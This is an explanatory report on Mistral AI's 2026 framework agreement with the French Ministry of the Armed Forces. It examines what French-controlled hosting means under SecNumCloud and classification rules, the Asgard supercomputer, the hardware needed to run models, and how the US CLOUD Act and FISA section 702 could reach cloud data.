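# Mistral AI's agreement with the French armed forces: French-controlled infrastructure and models trained on defence data

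## What the ministry and Mistral agreed

Mistral AI is a Paris company that develops large language models, AI systems that read and write text and often also handle images and computer code. On 8 January 2026, France's Ministry of the Armed Forces (Ministère des Armées) announced that it had awarded Mistral a framework agreement, a contract that sets the terms for individual orders public bodies place later. The agreement gives the French armed forces and public bodies under the ministry access to Mistral's models, software and services. AMIAD, the ministry's agency for defence AI, oversees it.

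When the agreement became public, Mistral promised to run its systems on France's own infrastructure and to fine-tune its models on defence data. The choice of infrastructure affects who could read military data or cut off a service the forces had come to rely on. Fine-tuning affects how useful a general-purpose model can become to a staff officer or a naval engineer, and what happens to the secrets in the training data. Neither party has published the contract, and much of the commentary on the deal is therefore inferred from a few sentences.

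Most of Mistral's business is civilian. Euronext's *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, a July 2026 news report, lists Mistral's target markets as manufacturing, financial services and defence, and includes Microsoft and Nvidia among its investors. Defence brings in 10 to 15 percent of revenue, according to a May 2026 AFP story carried by Space War, and the company has active contracts with the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg.

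### Models, weights and clouds

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called model weights. Developers start with nearly random numbers and gradually adjust them, using an enormous body of text, until the model predicts text well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can then run the model without further contact with the company that made it. *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* (TechRepublic, 2026) attributes some of Mistral's appeal to its release of weights under a permissive licence, which lets customers download a model, modify it and run it on their own machines.

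Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. When an officer types a question and attaches a document, the computer that holds the model's weights processes both and returns an answer. During processing, the question and the document are ordinarily held in that computer's memory in readable form, which is the simplest reason why an army cares whose computer it uses.

Mistral promised fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised body of data, changing its weights. A model fine-tuned on ship maintenance reports, for example, might learn the navy's abbreviations and how fault descriptions are usually written. Retrieval is a lighter alternative in which software finds relevant documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model without changing its weights. Mistral may well supply retrieval too, since the techniques combine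 easily, but the public statements do not mention it.

Cloud computing means renting computers that someone else operates and using them over a network. The customer doesn't have to buy or maintain the machines, but the operator has physical access to them. A ministry can avoid this by buying its own computers and having security-cleared staff run them, but that takes money and engineers, who are scarce.

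### AMIAD

A decree of 23 April 2024 created the Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD), which began work on 1 May. Much of the agreement depends on how the agency uses its powers. Under the Ministère des Armées' *Instruction relative à l'organisation et au fonctionnement de l'agence ministérielle* (2024), the director answers to the minister through a committee that the minister chairs and that includes the chief of the defence staff and the head of armaments procurement. The director may sign defence contracts and acts as the ministry's technical authority on defence AI. One unit of the agency sets the method for evaluating outside products. AMIAD also builds AI itself, so its engineers can check the work of the suppliers it pays.

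The agency had a little over 100 staff at the start of 2025 and planned to reach 300 in 2026, 250 of them in technical roles and 50 in research, according to the Ministère des Armées' press kit *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA*. Its main site is at Bruz in Brittany, and its research centre is at Palaiseau, south of Paris.

Bertrand Rondepierre, the director of AMIAD and a former Google research manager, told a parliamentary committee on 29 January 2025 that the agency does some work itself, commissions some, and does some jointly with partners (transcript in Theatrum Belli, *Audition du directeur de l'agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD)*, 2025). He said the joint work is done because the ministry's data are confidential and cannot circulate freely. This suggests that a private company could fine-tune models on military data by having its engineers work with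 the ministry's on data that stay with the ministry. However, Rondepierre was describing a general method a year before the agreement, and nothing public ties the Mistral contract to it.

Rondepierre also told the committee that Mistral was attractive for its French roots and international reputation. The company would gain too, because few of its other clients work on satellite or hyperspectral imagery (pictures that record many more bands of light than the eye sees), and working for the armed forces would show other customers that it was serious. But Rondepierre did not want to turn Mistral into a defence company, because that would pull it away from its original business.

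### From the 2025 protocol to the contract

By that hearing, Rondepierre was already speaking of a partnership with Mistral as established. He formalised it five weeks later, on 4 March 2025, by signing a protocol with Guillaume Lample, Mistral's co-founder and chief scientist. They signed at the opening of the Palaiseau research centre, in the presence of Sébastien Lecornu, then armed forces minister. The Ministère des Armées's *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025) described the protocol as having two parts.

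The first part was joint research on multimodal models (which take in images or sound as well as text), robotics, automation, and embedded models, which are small enough to run on board a vehicle or device. The second was to industrialise certain products for French defence, turning prototypes into tools the forces can use routinely. The ministry called this the start of a "strategic rapprochement" and wrote of a future partnership. It gave no sum for the work with Mistral, and its release did not cover where the models would run or fine-tuning them on defence data.

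Nine months later, the ministry turned the relationship into a procurement contract. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* dates the notification of the agreement to 16 December 2025, citing the ministry release that made it public on 8 January 2026. In French public procurement, notification is when the buyer sends the signed contract to the supplier and the contract takes effect.

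The March 2025 protocol appears to have continued alongside the framework agreement, with the first covering research collaboration and the second purchasing. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026), a customer page from April 2026, repeats the protocol's research themes and industrialisation clause almost word for word and includes no terms from the framework agreement. Reports about "the partnership" often do not make clear which arrangement they refer to.

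### Who may order, and what the ministry has committed itself to

Marchandon (2026), in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, the Reuters report of the announcement, gives the fullest account of who may use the contract. The armed forces, the ministry's directorates and its services may, and so may affiliated public bodies such as these:

- the Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), whose work includes France's nuclear warheads;
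- the national aerospace research office (ONERA);
- the navy's hydrographic and oceanographic service (SHOM), which produces its charts.

The words "such as" suggest that the list is illustrative. The bodies it names handle material of very different sensitivity, from sea charts on public sale to warhead simulations. Such material should not share a computer, so a single hosting arrangement probably does not serve every body on the list.

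A framework agreement settles the supplier and the conditions under which individual bodies can order, and much of the obligation to pay arises only when they do. An ordinary purchase instead fixes what the buyer gets, when and for how much, and the buyer then owes the money. Other French defence contracts on TED, the European Union's register of public tenders, illustrate the pattern. One agreement, for software to manage flight-test configurations, combines a firm part with a part that depends on later orders. In the notice, the buyer gives an estimated amount and adds that the figure does not commit the State. Another agreement, with a single supplier, has a lump-sum portion, divided into firm and optional stages, and a portion for purchase orders.

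Whether Mistral's agreement has a firm part is not public. If it has none, the ministry may not yet have owed Mistral anything on 8 January 2026. The ministry had announced permission to buy on settled terms, so headlines about France deploying Mistral "across" its military overstated the news. TechRepublic more accurately contrasts the framework with a single-use contract and stresses its flexibility, since the ministry can try several tools, adapt them and extend them from one branch to another.

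### Two statements, two sets of claims

The ministry announced the agreement in a release, and Mistral announced it in a statement on LinkedIn. Marchandon drew on both. DefenseMirror's *Mistral AI Wins French Defence Deal to Deploy Advanced AI Systems* (2026) closely follows Mistral's wording and seems to be a longer paraphrase of it.

| Point | The ministry | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Armed forces, directorates, services and affiliated bodies (Marchandon) | Armed forces, and research institutions and agencies under the ministry (DefenseMirror) |
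| To what | AI models, software and services (Marchandon) | Models, products, and teams of scientists and engineers (DefenseMirror) |
| Oversight | AMIAD (Marchandon) | No claim in these reports |
| Where it runs | No claim in these reports | "France's own infrastructure" (Marchandon) |
| Fine-tuning | No claim in these reports | On defence data, for operational needs (Marchandon), with deployment at scale (DefenseMirror) |
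| Date of notification | 16 December 2025 (Army Recognition) | No claim in these reports |

Both of the promises that drew attention to the deal are in the right-hand column. Mistral made them in a LinkedIn post, and the press reports do not attribute either of them to the ministry. The contract probably contains matching clauses on hosting and data, since AMIAD is unlikely to have let a supplier announce terms it had not accepted, but this is an inference. A LinkedIn post is not binding in the way a contract clause is, and its wording can be looser.

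The wording on infrastructure is loose enough that news outlets interpreted it differently within days. TechRepublic reported that the technology would run entirely on France's own systems "rather than on foreign or commercial cloud platforms". The sentence it quotes from Mistral is less restrictive, because a data centre that a French company owns and rents out could also count as France's own infrastructure. Army Recognition describes the contract as centred on secure deployment options, including on-premises machines and private cloud, which leaves room for more than one arrangement, but it does not attribute that description to the ministry.

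Marchandon, DefenseMirror and TechRepublic all say the fine-tuning is for operational needs, and none reports a promise about administrative ones. The distinction matters somewhat inside the ministry. *Innovation : AMIAD, une agence clé pour l'IA de défense* (2026), a ministry text reposted by AASSDN, an association of former intelligence staff, sorts military AI into three fields. Embedded AI goes into weapons, sensors and robots. Operations AI supports intelligence, image analysis, cybersecurity and rapid decisions. "Organic" AI serves support functions such as personnel, health and finance. Under that scheme, a promise about operational needs would leave out the third field.

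Mistral's tools may still be used in the ministry's offices. The directorates and services that can place orders do a great deal of administrative work, and a company's communications team may use "operational" to mean little more than "practical". The agreement covers administrative use, but the fine-tuning promise, as the press reported it, does not mention it.

The ministry also had an office assistant before the agreement. In February 2025 it announced that all its staff, civilian and military, would have GenIAl.intradef, a platform on its internal network that answers questions, summarises, translates, transcribes speech and turns scanned pages into text (Ministère des Armées, 2025). A team in the ministry's administrative secretariat built the platform, and its chat model had already been adapted to the ministry's vocabulary. The release does not mention Mistral, so it gives no reason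 to assume that the ministry's routine office AI is Mistral's work or that the ministry needed Mistral to adapt a model to its vocabulary.

### What is not public

Army Recognition describes the value of the contract as undisclosed. AFP's figure for defence revenue is little help in estimating it, because it combines three countries' armed forces without a breakdown. Defence ministries often keep prices secret, but not always. In a TED notice for helicopter spare parts, the same ministry published a ceiling of €201.25 million and explained that it went straight to Airbus Helicopters because no other company supplies those parts.

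The duration of the military agreement is uncertain. Army Recognition calls it a three-year deal, but it attributes only the notification date and AMIAD's role, not the duration, to the ministry's release. Marchandon gives no duration. The alternative dates of 2026 to 2030 appear to come from confusion with a separate Franco-German plan, described by TechRepublic, to bring Mistral and the German software company SAP into civil administration. Three years is therefore the better-supported figure and would take the agreement to December 2028, but it lacks confirmation from the ministry.

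Other gaps bear more directly on the two promises. Neither side has publicly named the models. If Mistral releases their weights to everybody, the ministry could keep running them whatever happened to the company. If not, its position depends on what the contract lets it keep. The sites have not been made public either, though the ministry's classified supercomputer, Asgard, is the obvious candidate. It is also unclear whether "defence data" means maintenance manuals, intelligence reports or something else. Nor is it publicly known who will hold the fine-tuned weights, or whether Mistral may reuse anything it learns in making them.

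It is also unclear how the ministry chose Mistral. The ministry's designation of defence AI as an essential security interest, which eases exceptional purchasing procedures, cannot have been the basis of the award because it came six months later, in June 2026 (AASSDN's *Intelligence artificielle : L'IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026) reproduces the release).

### Uses reported so far

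As of January 2026, the ministry and Mistral had not disclosed specific uses, according to TechRepublic. Army Recognition suggested several for the army, including translating technical manuals, searching maintenance libraries and drafting briefing packs, but said it had inferred these from the scope of the agreement and Mistral's catalogue. The suggestions are sensible, though they are roughly what any large organisation does with a language model.

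The French technology site Numerama gave more detail on 31 October 2026, when it published an interview with Alain Droniou, AMIAD's technical deputy director. The site's presentation of the interview, in *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026), lists three purposes for the partnership: drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running the robotic unit Pendragon. *Guerre des drones*, Theatrum Belli's account of a French Senate report, describes Pendragon as a combat unit planned for 2027.

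These three uses match the ministry's three fields. Drafting contracts is support work, planning naval missions is operations, and a robotic unit needs embedded AI. If Numerama's list is right, Mistral's role is already wider than the "operational needs" cited in January and includes both administrative work and combat units. However, the list is a journalist's summary and doesn't show how far along each use is. Pendragon, the robotic unit, cannot yet be in service if it is due in 2027. Robotics was also a research theme of the March 2025 protocol, so that work may be unrelated to orders under the framework agreement.

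Mistral is unlikely to provide the missing details. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told AFP in May 2026 that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business", Space War reported. He was answering an ethical question about whether an AI company should limit how armed forces use its models, and his answer leaves those limits to the ministry.

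## What counts as French-controlled infrastructure

Vendors of computing services use the word "sovereign" as loosely as Mistral used "France's own infrastructure", and apply it even to some services that American companies run. The word covers five separate properties:

- location, meaning the country where the machines stand;
- ownership, both of the machines and of the company that rents them out;
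- operation, meaning whose staff administer the machines, install updates and replace failed parts;
- law, meaning which states can give the operator binding orders;
- connection, meaning whether the machines have a link to outside networks.

A data centre's location is the easiest criterion to advertise, but it offers little protection by itself. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, explained why in its July 2024 *Recommandations pour l'hébergement dans le cloud des systèmes d'information sensibles*. Some countries' extraterritorial laws oblige cloud companies to give their customers' data to the authorities, and the customers may have no appeal and may never find out. The US CLOUD Act, for instance, binds an American company even when its data centre is in France.

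A French prime ministerial circular of 5 February 2026, as summarised by the legal news site Mondaq, defines digital sovereignty as immunity from non-European extraterritorial law, the ability to replace a component, and French or European control of key technologies. The definition does not include location. The circular ranks sovereignty second, after performance, among the State's aims when it buys digital services.

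### SecNumCloud

France tests commercial clouds on several of these properties through SecNumCloud, a qualification that ANSSI awards to individual cloud services. Version 3.2 of ANSSI's requirements, *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), introduced the current rules protecting against foreign law. The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the European Union. Shareholders based outside the EU may each hold at most 24 percent of the capital or votes, and together at most 39 percent, counting indirect holdings. They also may not have a contractual veto or the right to appoint most of the board.

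The shareholding limits apply to the cloud provider, not to the company whose model it runs. Microsoft and Nvidia are investors in Mistral, but a qualified French cloud can offer Mistral's models however large their stakes are, as long as they do not control Mistral. If Mistral sought the qualification for its own data centres, the limits would apply to its shareholders.

A provider may use foreign suppliers under two conditions. A supplier based outside the EU, or controlled from outside it, must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data, or technical records such as activity logs and administrators' identities. The provider must also be able to keep the service going without that supplier, either with its own skills or with services available from at least two other companies. (A supplier that holds the qualification itself does not have to guarantee this.)

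SecNumCloud requires providers to store and process data in the EU and to administer the service from there, but they need not be in France. A Dutch company with servers in Germany could qualify. In April 2025 the armed forces ministry advised defence companies to use platforms qualified under SecNumCloud version 3.2 and, where their data are sensitive enough, to make sure that the servers are in France (Direction de l'Industrie de Défense's *Fiche réflexe Cloud* (2025)).

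ANSSI acknowledges that the qualification gives customers contractual commitments, but no strong technical guarantee, that the provider will not read their data. It advises customers to encrypt the data with keys they control. That works well for stored files but less well for a language model, which ordinarily needs readable text to produce an answer. ANSSI also says customers should not treat virtualisation, the usual way of dividing one computer among several customers, as equivalent to physical separation.

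Leaving a qualified service is easier than leaving many ordinary ones. The provider must let the customer recover all its data in a documented format, including data the service derived from the customer's data. On a broad reading, this might include the weights of a model fine-tuned on the service, although the model's licence could still restrict how the customer used them. The provider must then erase its copies. If the provider loses the qualification, the customer can end the contract without penalty.

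The qualification is now compulsory for some State data. A 2021 government circular had told ministries to use qualified clouds for sensitive data. Article 31 of the SREN law of 21 May 2024 strengthened that policy, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale. The article applies when State bodies choose to outsource the hosting of particularly sensitive data. An implementing decree took effect on 17 April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Decree No. 2026-272 on sensitive data protection in cloud services*). In August, a prime ministerial order made SecNumCloud 3.2 mandatory for the State's most sensitive data in private companies' clouds, according to *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire pour les données* (Boero, 2026).

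Mistral's agreement took effect eight months before that order. The obligation does not seem to apply to computers that a ministry runs itself, because that is not outsourcing.

### Four ways to run a model

Neither party has said which of the following arrangements it uses for the ministry.

The first is a foreign-run cloud. In July 2026 Microsoft and Mistral announced a larger alliance and promised "sovereign" AI on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, including in a disconnected mode. Belfiore (2026) objected in *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue* that "sovereign" has a precise legal definition in France, which the deal does not meet. Microsoft's American headquarters would be enough to disqualify it as a SecNumCloud provider.

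The same deal shows that a service can have some of the five properties without the others. Microsoft is to spend several billion dollars to use part of Mistral's computing capacity in Europe. A customer of a Microsoft service running on that capacity could have its data in Europe, on a French company's machines, while Microsoft ran the service and remained subject to American law. A disconnected version would be harder to reach from outside, but the customer would still need to know who maintained it and where its updates came from. The deal is commercial and separate from the military agreement.

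French-run clouds on foreign software are meant to keep the American technology but replace the American operator. S3NS sells services built on Google Cloud's technology and describes itself as a French-law company "entirely controlled by Thales", the French defence and electronics group (S3NS). It holds the SecNumCloud qualification. According to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, each Google update goes first to a quarantine environment that contains no customer data. S3NS opens the program files with automated tools, checks them against security criteria and compares the new version's behaviour with the old one's before deciding whether to install the update on the systems customers use.

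These checks are a serious obstacle to a hostile update, but S3NS handles an average of about five million component updates a year, and any automated inspection at that scale could miss a well-hidden flaw. Although the product's day-to-day operation is French, its future development depends on an American company because Google's engineers still write the software.

Bleu applies the same idea to Microsoft's services. Orange Business names Capgemini and Orange, both French, as Bleu's owners. Bleu became generally available in October 2026 with several dozen services and planned to offer about a hundred by the end of the year (Clapaud (2026), *Le cloud Bleu est là*). Qualification is a separate step, which Orange expected in the first half of 2026, according to ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering*.

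The third arrangement is a French cloud, which removes the foreign cloud supplier. The founders of NumSpot, one such cloud, are Banque des Territoires (a public investor), Bouygues Telecom, Dassault Systèmes and Docaposte, according to LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine* (2026). On 1 September 2026, NumSpot (2026) announced SecNumCloud qualification for its infrastructure service, which rents out basic computing and storage. Two weeks later, it launched a managed service for Mistral's models, hosted in France and aimed at companies and public bodies.

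ANSSI qualifies individual services, so a company with a qualified service may still sell unqualified ones. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI s'allie à NumSpot pour proposer une IA hébergée en France* described the managed offer as still undergoing qualification. A buyer who needs a qualified service has to ask whether the qualification covers the AI service as well as the machines it runs on, and have that written into the contract.

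Mistral also lets French cloud providers run models whose weights it does not publish. Numspot deploys the full Mistral range, including its best proprietary models, for Caisse des Dépôts, a state-owned financial institution. The State's digital directorate, DINUM (2025), arranged a trial of Mistral's proprietary models, due to run until June 2026, on dedicated SecNumCloud infrastructure with Outscale, another French provider. The armed forces ministry might therefore be able to use Mistral's proprietary models without running them on Mistral's own servers.

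In the fourth arrangement, the ministry runs the machines, and a supplier delivers the software but has no standing access. The table compares the four arrangements, with the supercomputer Asgard, described below, as the example of the fourth.

| Property | Foreign-run cloud (Azure) | French-run cloud on foreign software (S3NS, Bleu) | French cloud (NumSpot) | Ministry-run machines (Asgard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
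| Location | Can be in Europe | In the EU, if qualified | France | Military site near Paris |
| Ownership | Foreign company, which may rent machines from a European one | Operator owned by French companies | Operator owned by French companies and a public investor | The ministry |
| Operation | Foreign company | French company, with updates written abroad | French company | French control, with cleared French citizens doing maintenance |
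| Law binding the operator | Foreign law as well as French and EU law | French and EU law, with foreign law binding the software supplier | French and EU law | French law |
| Connection | Normally connected, with a disconnected mode on offer | Connected | Connected | No internet connection |

On these five properties, the largest change is from the foreign-run cloud to the French-run cloud on foreign software, because the operator is no longer subject to foreign law. Moving from there to a French cloud mainly reduces dependence on a software supplier. Only ministry-run machines keep the data out of another company's data centre.

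### Which data may go where

French rules sort information by the harm its disclosure would cause. The two classified levels are Secret and Très Secret (top secret), according to a March 2021 note from the prime minister's defence and security secretariat (SGDSN (2021)). Très Secret is for information whose disclosure would have exceptionally grave consequences for national defence and security. Below them, Diffusion Restreinte (restricted distribution) marks unclassified information that only people who need it should see. A further marking, Spécial France, limits access to French nationals.

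Ministère des Armées' *Arrêté du 15 mars 2021 portant approbation de l'instruction ministérielle no 900* (2021) contains the ministry's rules for handling all of this. The rules also protect information that the ministry considers sensitive but that is neither classified nor marked Diffusion Restreinte. They bind the ministry's staffs, directorates and services, the military division of the Atomic Energy Commission, and companies under contract with either, so Mistral must follow them as a contractor.

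For Diffusion Restreinte, ANSSI recommends SecNumCloud-qualified services on dedicated hardware. This can be a cloud that the organisation runs for itself, one that several public bodies share (the State has two, Pi and Nubo), or a commercial service with machines reserved for a single customer. Dedicated hardware is meant to stop an attacker who has broken into one customer's space from moving into another's. An organisation may still choose a qualified cloud with shared machines if it can justify this with a risk analysis.

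SecNumCloud qualification alone is not enough for this level. The organisation must also carry out a security accreditation of its own system, assessing the risks and setting any additional requirements. For material marked Spécial France, ANSSI asks for particular attention to the location of the servers and the nationality of the administrators, and suggests that a non-commercial cloud may be more suitable. An EU-wide qualification does not guarantee that the servers are in France or that the administrators are French, since it allows both to be elsewhere in the EU.

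Secret and Très Secret information goes on systems accredited specifically for classified material, to which ANSSI's cloud recommendations do not apply. A June 2025 presentation on sensitive data in mixed hosting environments, by officials of the data protection authority and ANSSI, also excludes both levels (Della Valle and Passani (2025), in *Les données sensibles dans un environnement hybride*).

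### Were ordinary clouds already closed to classified data?

If classified systems were already barred from the public cloud, Mistral's hosting promise changed less than it seemed to. The cloud guidance does not settle this, because it leaves classified systems out without forbidding their use there. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* rules out storing military recordings in a public cloud, but it cites no regulation.

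The ministry's instruction gives better grounds for ruling out an ordinary commercial cloud. It is meant to prevent disclosure to an "unqualified third party", whether a person or a company. It sets out procedures for clearing companies, writing a security plan into each contract and checking that a contractor's systems are fit to process classified data (Ministère des Armées). An ordinary commercial cloud has administrators without French clearance and machines shared by unrelated customers. It would count as an unqualified third party, so putting a Secret document on it would amount to prohibited disclosure.

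These rules suggest that classified data were, in practice, already barred from ordinary commercial clouds before Mistral promised anything. A company could still build a separate cloud with cleared staff on protected sites, and Army Recognition notes that the US Department of Defense combines its own computing centres with classified clouds. Mistral's promise still matters for classified work, because a supplier must be willing to install its models on someone else's machines to take part, and one that sold its model only as an online service could not.

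The promise matters most for sensitive information that is not classified, which probably includes much of what a language model would handle in a ministry, such as draft contracts, maintenance records, personnel files and internal briefings. For this information, the rules let the ministry use its own computers, a qualified cloud with dedicated machines or, with a justification, a qualified cloud with shared ones. All three could be described as "France's own infrastructure", but they differ considerably in who can read the data.

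### Asgard

The ministry's best-documented machine for AI is Asgard, a classified supercomputer at Mont-Valérien, a military site in Suresnes, west of Paris. Ministère des Armées (2024) announced on 24 October that it had awarded the contract jointly to Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American computer maker, and Orange, the French telecoms company. The ministry planned delivery for autumn 2025 and full operation by the end of that year. RSIS's *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, dates the start of operations to September 2025.

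The ministry called Asgard the most powerful classified supercomputer dedicated to AI in Europe. That compares it only with other classified AI machines in Europe, and the announcement did not give its chip count or processing speed, so outsiders cannot easily check the claim or work out how many users the machine could serve.

Asgard has no internet connection, and French citizens with national defence clearance maintain it. Army Recognition adds that it sits on an air-gapped classified network, physically cut off from outside networks, with internal partitions and strict identity checks. Because of the air gap, someone has to carry a model's weights in on a physical medium, after inspection, and do the same for every later version. The supplier cannot log in remotely to fix a fault, and the system sends it no usage data.

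Asgard's hardware is largely American. RSIS reports that HPE designed the machine, Nvidia supplied its processors and Orange manages the software layer, with operation entirely under French control. Asgard still meets the criteria of location, operation, law and connection. But air-gapping it does not secure the supply of future chips and spare parts. The ministry planned for this in the same announcement, with an industrial programme under its procurement directorate that includes research on future computer designs.

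The ministry bought this capacity to train and specialise AI models for the armed forces and for defence companies. Army Recognition describes Asgard as a place where companies can bring their algorithms and their engineers can work with real military recordings that stay in national custody. That would suit a contract like Mistral's to fine-tune models on defence data. But none of these accounts says that Mistral's models run on Asgard, and the match between the machine's purpose and Mistral's promise is only circumstantial evidence that they do.

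An air-gapped machine is also unlikely to be the only infrastructure involved. A clerk drafting an unclassified contract normally works on an office network, which an air-gapped machine cannot serve directly. Moving that work to a classified system would add security procedures for no gain in secrecy. If the ministry uses Mistral's models widely, it probably needs other computers for everyday work, and the least is known about those.

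### What self-hosting demands

To do the job, other ministry computers would first need enough memory. To answer at a useful speed, a computer normally keeps all of a model's weights in the fast memory attached to its AI chips. Some models with published weights now have about a trillion weights, which take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits (2 bytes) each.

Engineers can shrink this by storing each weight less precisely, which is called quantisation. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, 8 bits 256 and 4 bits 16. The rounding usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and more at 4 bits than at 8. The table gives the minimum number of chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, a common size, and of eight-chip servers.

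| Precision | Memory for a trillion weights | 80-gigabyte chips | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2 terabytes | 25 | 4 |
| 8 bits | 1 terabyte | 13 | 2 |
| 4 bits | 0.5 terabytes | 7 | 1 |

These figures cover one copy of the model with nobody using it. Each conversation needs additional memory, and longer documents need more. Thousands of simultaneous users would need several copies. Chips with more memory would lower these figures. Fine-tuning all the weights takes several times as much memory as inference, because the computer must also store a correction for each weight and some record of earlier corrections.

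A trillion-parameter model is therefore too large for an ordinary office server, but it doesn't need a supercomputer. A ministry that could buy the Asgard supercomputer could also afford a few racks of servers able to run such a model at several sites. Smaller models need much less hardware. A model with 24 billion weights takes up 48 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, so it fits on a single chip, and it might be good enough for searching maintenance manuals.

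Staffing may be the tighter constraint. According to Le Monde Informatique, NumSpot's managed service handles the chips, storage, monitoring, updates and security, spreads requests across machines, and adds capacity as demand grows. A ministry that hosts its own models has to do all of this itself at every site and on every separate network, with cleared staff for classified systems. A small body such as the navy's hydrographic service would find that hard to justify alone. It would more likely share a ministry installation or, for its unclassified work, rent from a qualified French cloud.

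## How foreign law can reach data held by a cloud provider

A government can order a cloud company to hand over data, and the company's staff can usually retrieve it. French officials worry most about American orders, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google run most of Europe's cloud computing. In the French Senate report *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*, Richard (2025) puts the market share of three American companies at 63 percent. Richard notes that Chinese and Indian law also let the state demand data from companies.

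The argument against American providers has four premises:

1. The provider is subject to US jurisdiction, so an American court can punish it for disobeying.
2. The provider has possession, custody or control of the data.
3. US law can compel the provider to disclose the data wherever they are.
4. The provider may have to keep the disclosure secret from its customer.

To answer this argument, the company has to show that it is outside US jurisdiction or that it cannot access the data. A promise to keep the data in France is not enough.

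The US government could use two laws to order a cloud provider to hand over data. The CLOUD Act is for criminal investigations, and section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is for intelligence collection. Section 702 is much better suited to obtaining another country's military secrets, though people in France often treat the two laws as a single threat.

### The CLOUD Act and the emails in Dublin

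In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which it stored in Dublin. It argued that the Stored Communications Act of 1986, the basis of the warrant, did not apply abroad. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from within the United States, so the disclosure would take place there.

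Two judges in New York sided with the government, but an appeals court sided with Microsoft in July 2016. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. In March, Congress passed the CLOUD Act as part of a large spending bill, and the government obtained a new warrant under it. The Court then dismissed the case as moot, without ruling on the question.

The relevant clause, section 2713 of title 18 of the US Code, applies to companies that provide electronic communications or that store and process data for the public over a network. When the law requires them to preserve or disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", they must do so whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The clause settled that existing kinds of order cover data held abroad, as the government had argued in the Dublin case, and did not create a new kind.

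A prosecutor ordinarily needs a warrant to obtain the contents of a customer's files. To issue one, a judge must find probable cause to believe that the data contain evidence of a crime under US jurisdiction. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, described a narrower test at a sworn hearing in May 2026, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). She said the crime had to be serious and specific, and gave terrorism and child abuse as examples. The warrant rules do not require the crime to be that serious, and Richard's account of them mentions no such requirement.

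The CLOUD Act reaches little military data, because documents such as naval maintenance manuals are rarely evidence of a crime under US law. Contracts and correspondence about arms sales are likelier targets, since US prosecutors pursue foreign companies for bribery and violations of US export controls. Airbus settled US charges of both kinds in 2020. Drafting arms contracts is a reported use of Mistral's models, so some of the ministry's ordinary office work could contain such material.

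A prosecutor with a warrant does not have to notify the customer, and a judge can forbid the provider from doing so. De Bilbao said that Microsoft passes requests on to its customers. Microsoft can do that only when no judge has forbidden it.

### Possession, custody or control

The phrase "possession, custody, or control" comes from American rules on producing evidence in lawsuits. A company clearly possesses the files on disks in its own data centre. Control is wider than possession, and American courts define it in two ways. Some ask whether the company has a legal right to obtain the data, while others ask only whether it has the practical ability. Under the second test, an administrator's password might count even if the customer's contract forbade its use.

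This is why an American cloud company gains little legal protection by putting its French business into a French subsidiary. The parent company can normally instruct the subsidiary, and a court can order it to do so. But few published decisions apply the test to cloud services under the CLOUD Act, and harder cases, such as a minority shareholder or a software supplier with occasional access for repairs, remain uncertain.

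If the customer alone holds the encryption keys, a provider ordered to hand over data can deliver only scrambled files. De Bilbao told the inquiry that Microsoft cannot supply data when the customer keeps the keys in its own safe, or when the data sit in a cloud with the SecNumCloud qualification. Arnaud David of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, argued that the law requires a provider to hand over only what it can technically reach. This protection is strong for stored archives but weaker for a language model in use.

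### Intelligence collection under section 702

Section 702 let US agencies surveil foreigners outside the United States without a warrant. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026), they did so with the compelled help of American companies that the law classes as electronic communication service providers. The category includes cloud companies.

Under this procedure, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence wrote a certification that set out how agencies would choose targets and handle what they collected. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works largely in secret, reviewed the certification and could approve it for up to a year. The agencies then chose individual targets themselves and sent directives to the companies. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community,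 cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

| | CLOUD Act | Section 702 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Evidence of a crime | Foreign intelligence |
| Court's role | Approves each warrant | Approves procedures once a year |
| Who may be a target | Anyone whose data probably contain such evidence | Foreigners believed to be abroad |
| Notice to the customer | Possible, unless a judge forbids it | The provider must protect the secrecy of the collection |
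| Status in December 2026 | In force | Repealed, with collection continuing under existing orders |

An intelligence agency has reason to want a foreign army's plans, and section 702 neither required it to suspect anyone of a crime nor exempted allies from surveillance.

It is less clear whether section 702 reached data stored in France. Richard says it covered the foreign servers of cloud providers based in the United States, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) calls it authority for "domestic" surveillance of people abroad. Section 702 had no equivalent of the CLOUD Act's clause on data outside the country. But it required providers to give whatever assistance the collection needed, so a provider that could retrieve the data from an American office might have had to do so. The directives that would settle the matter are classified.
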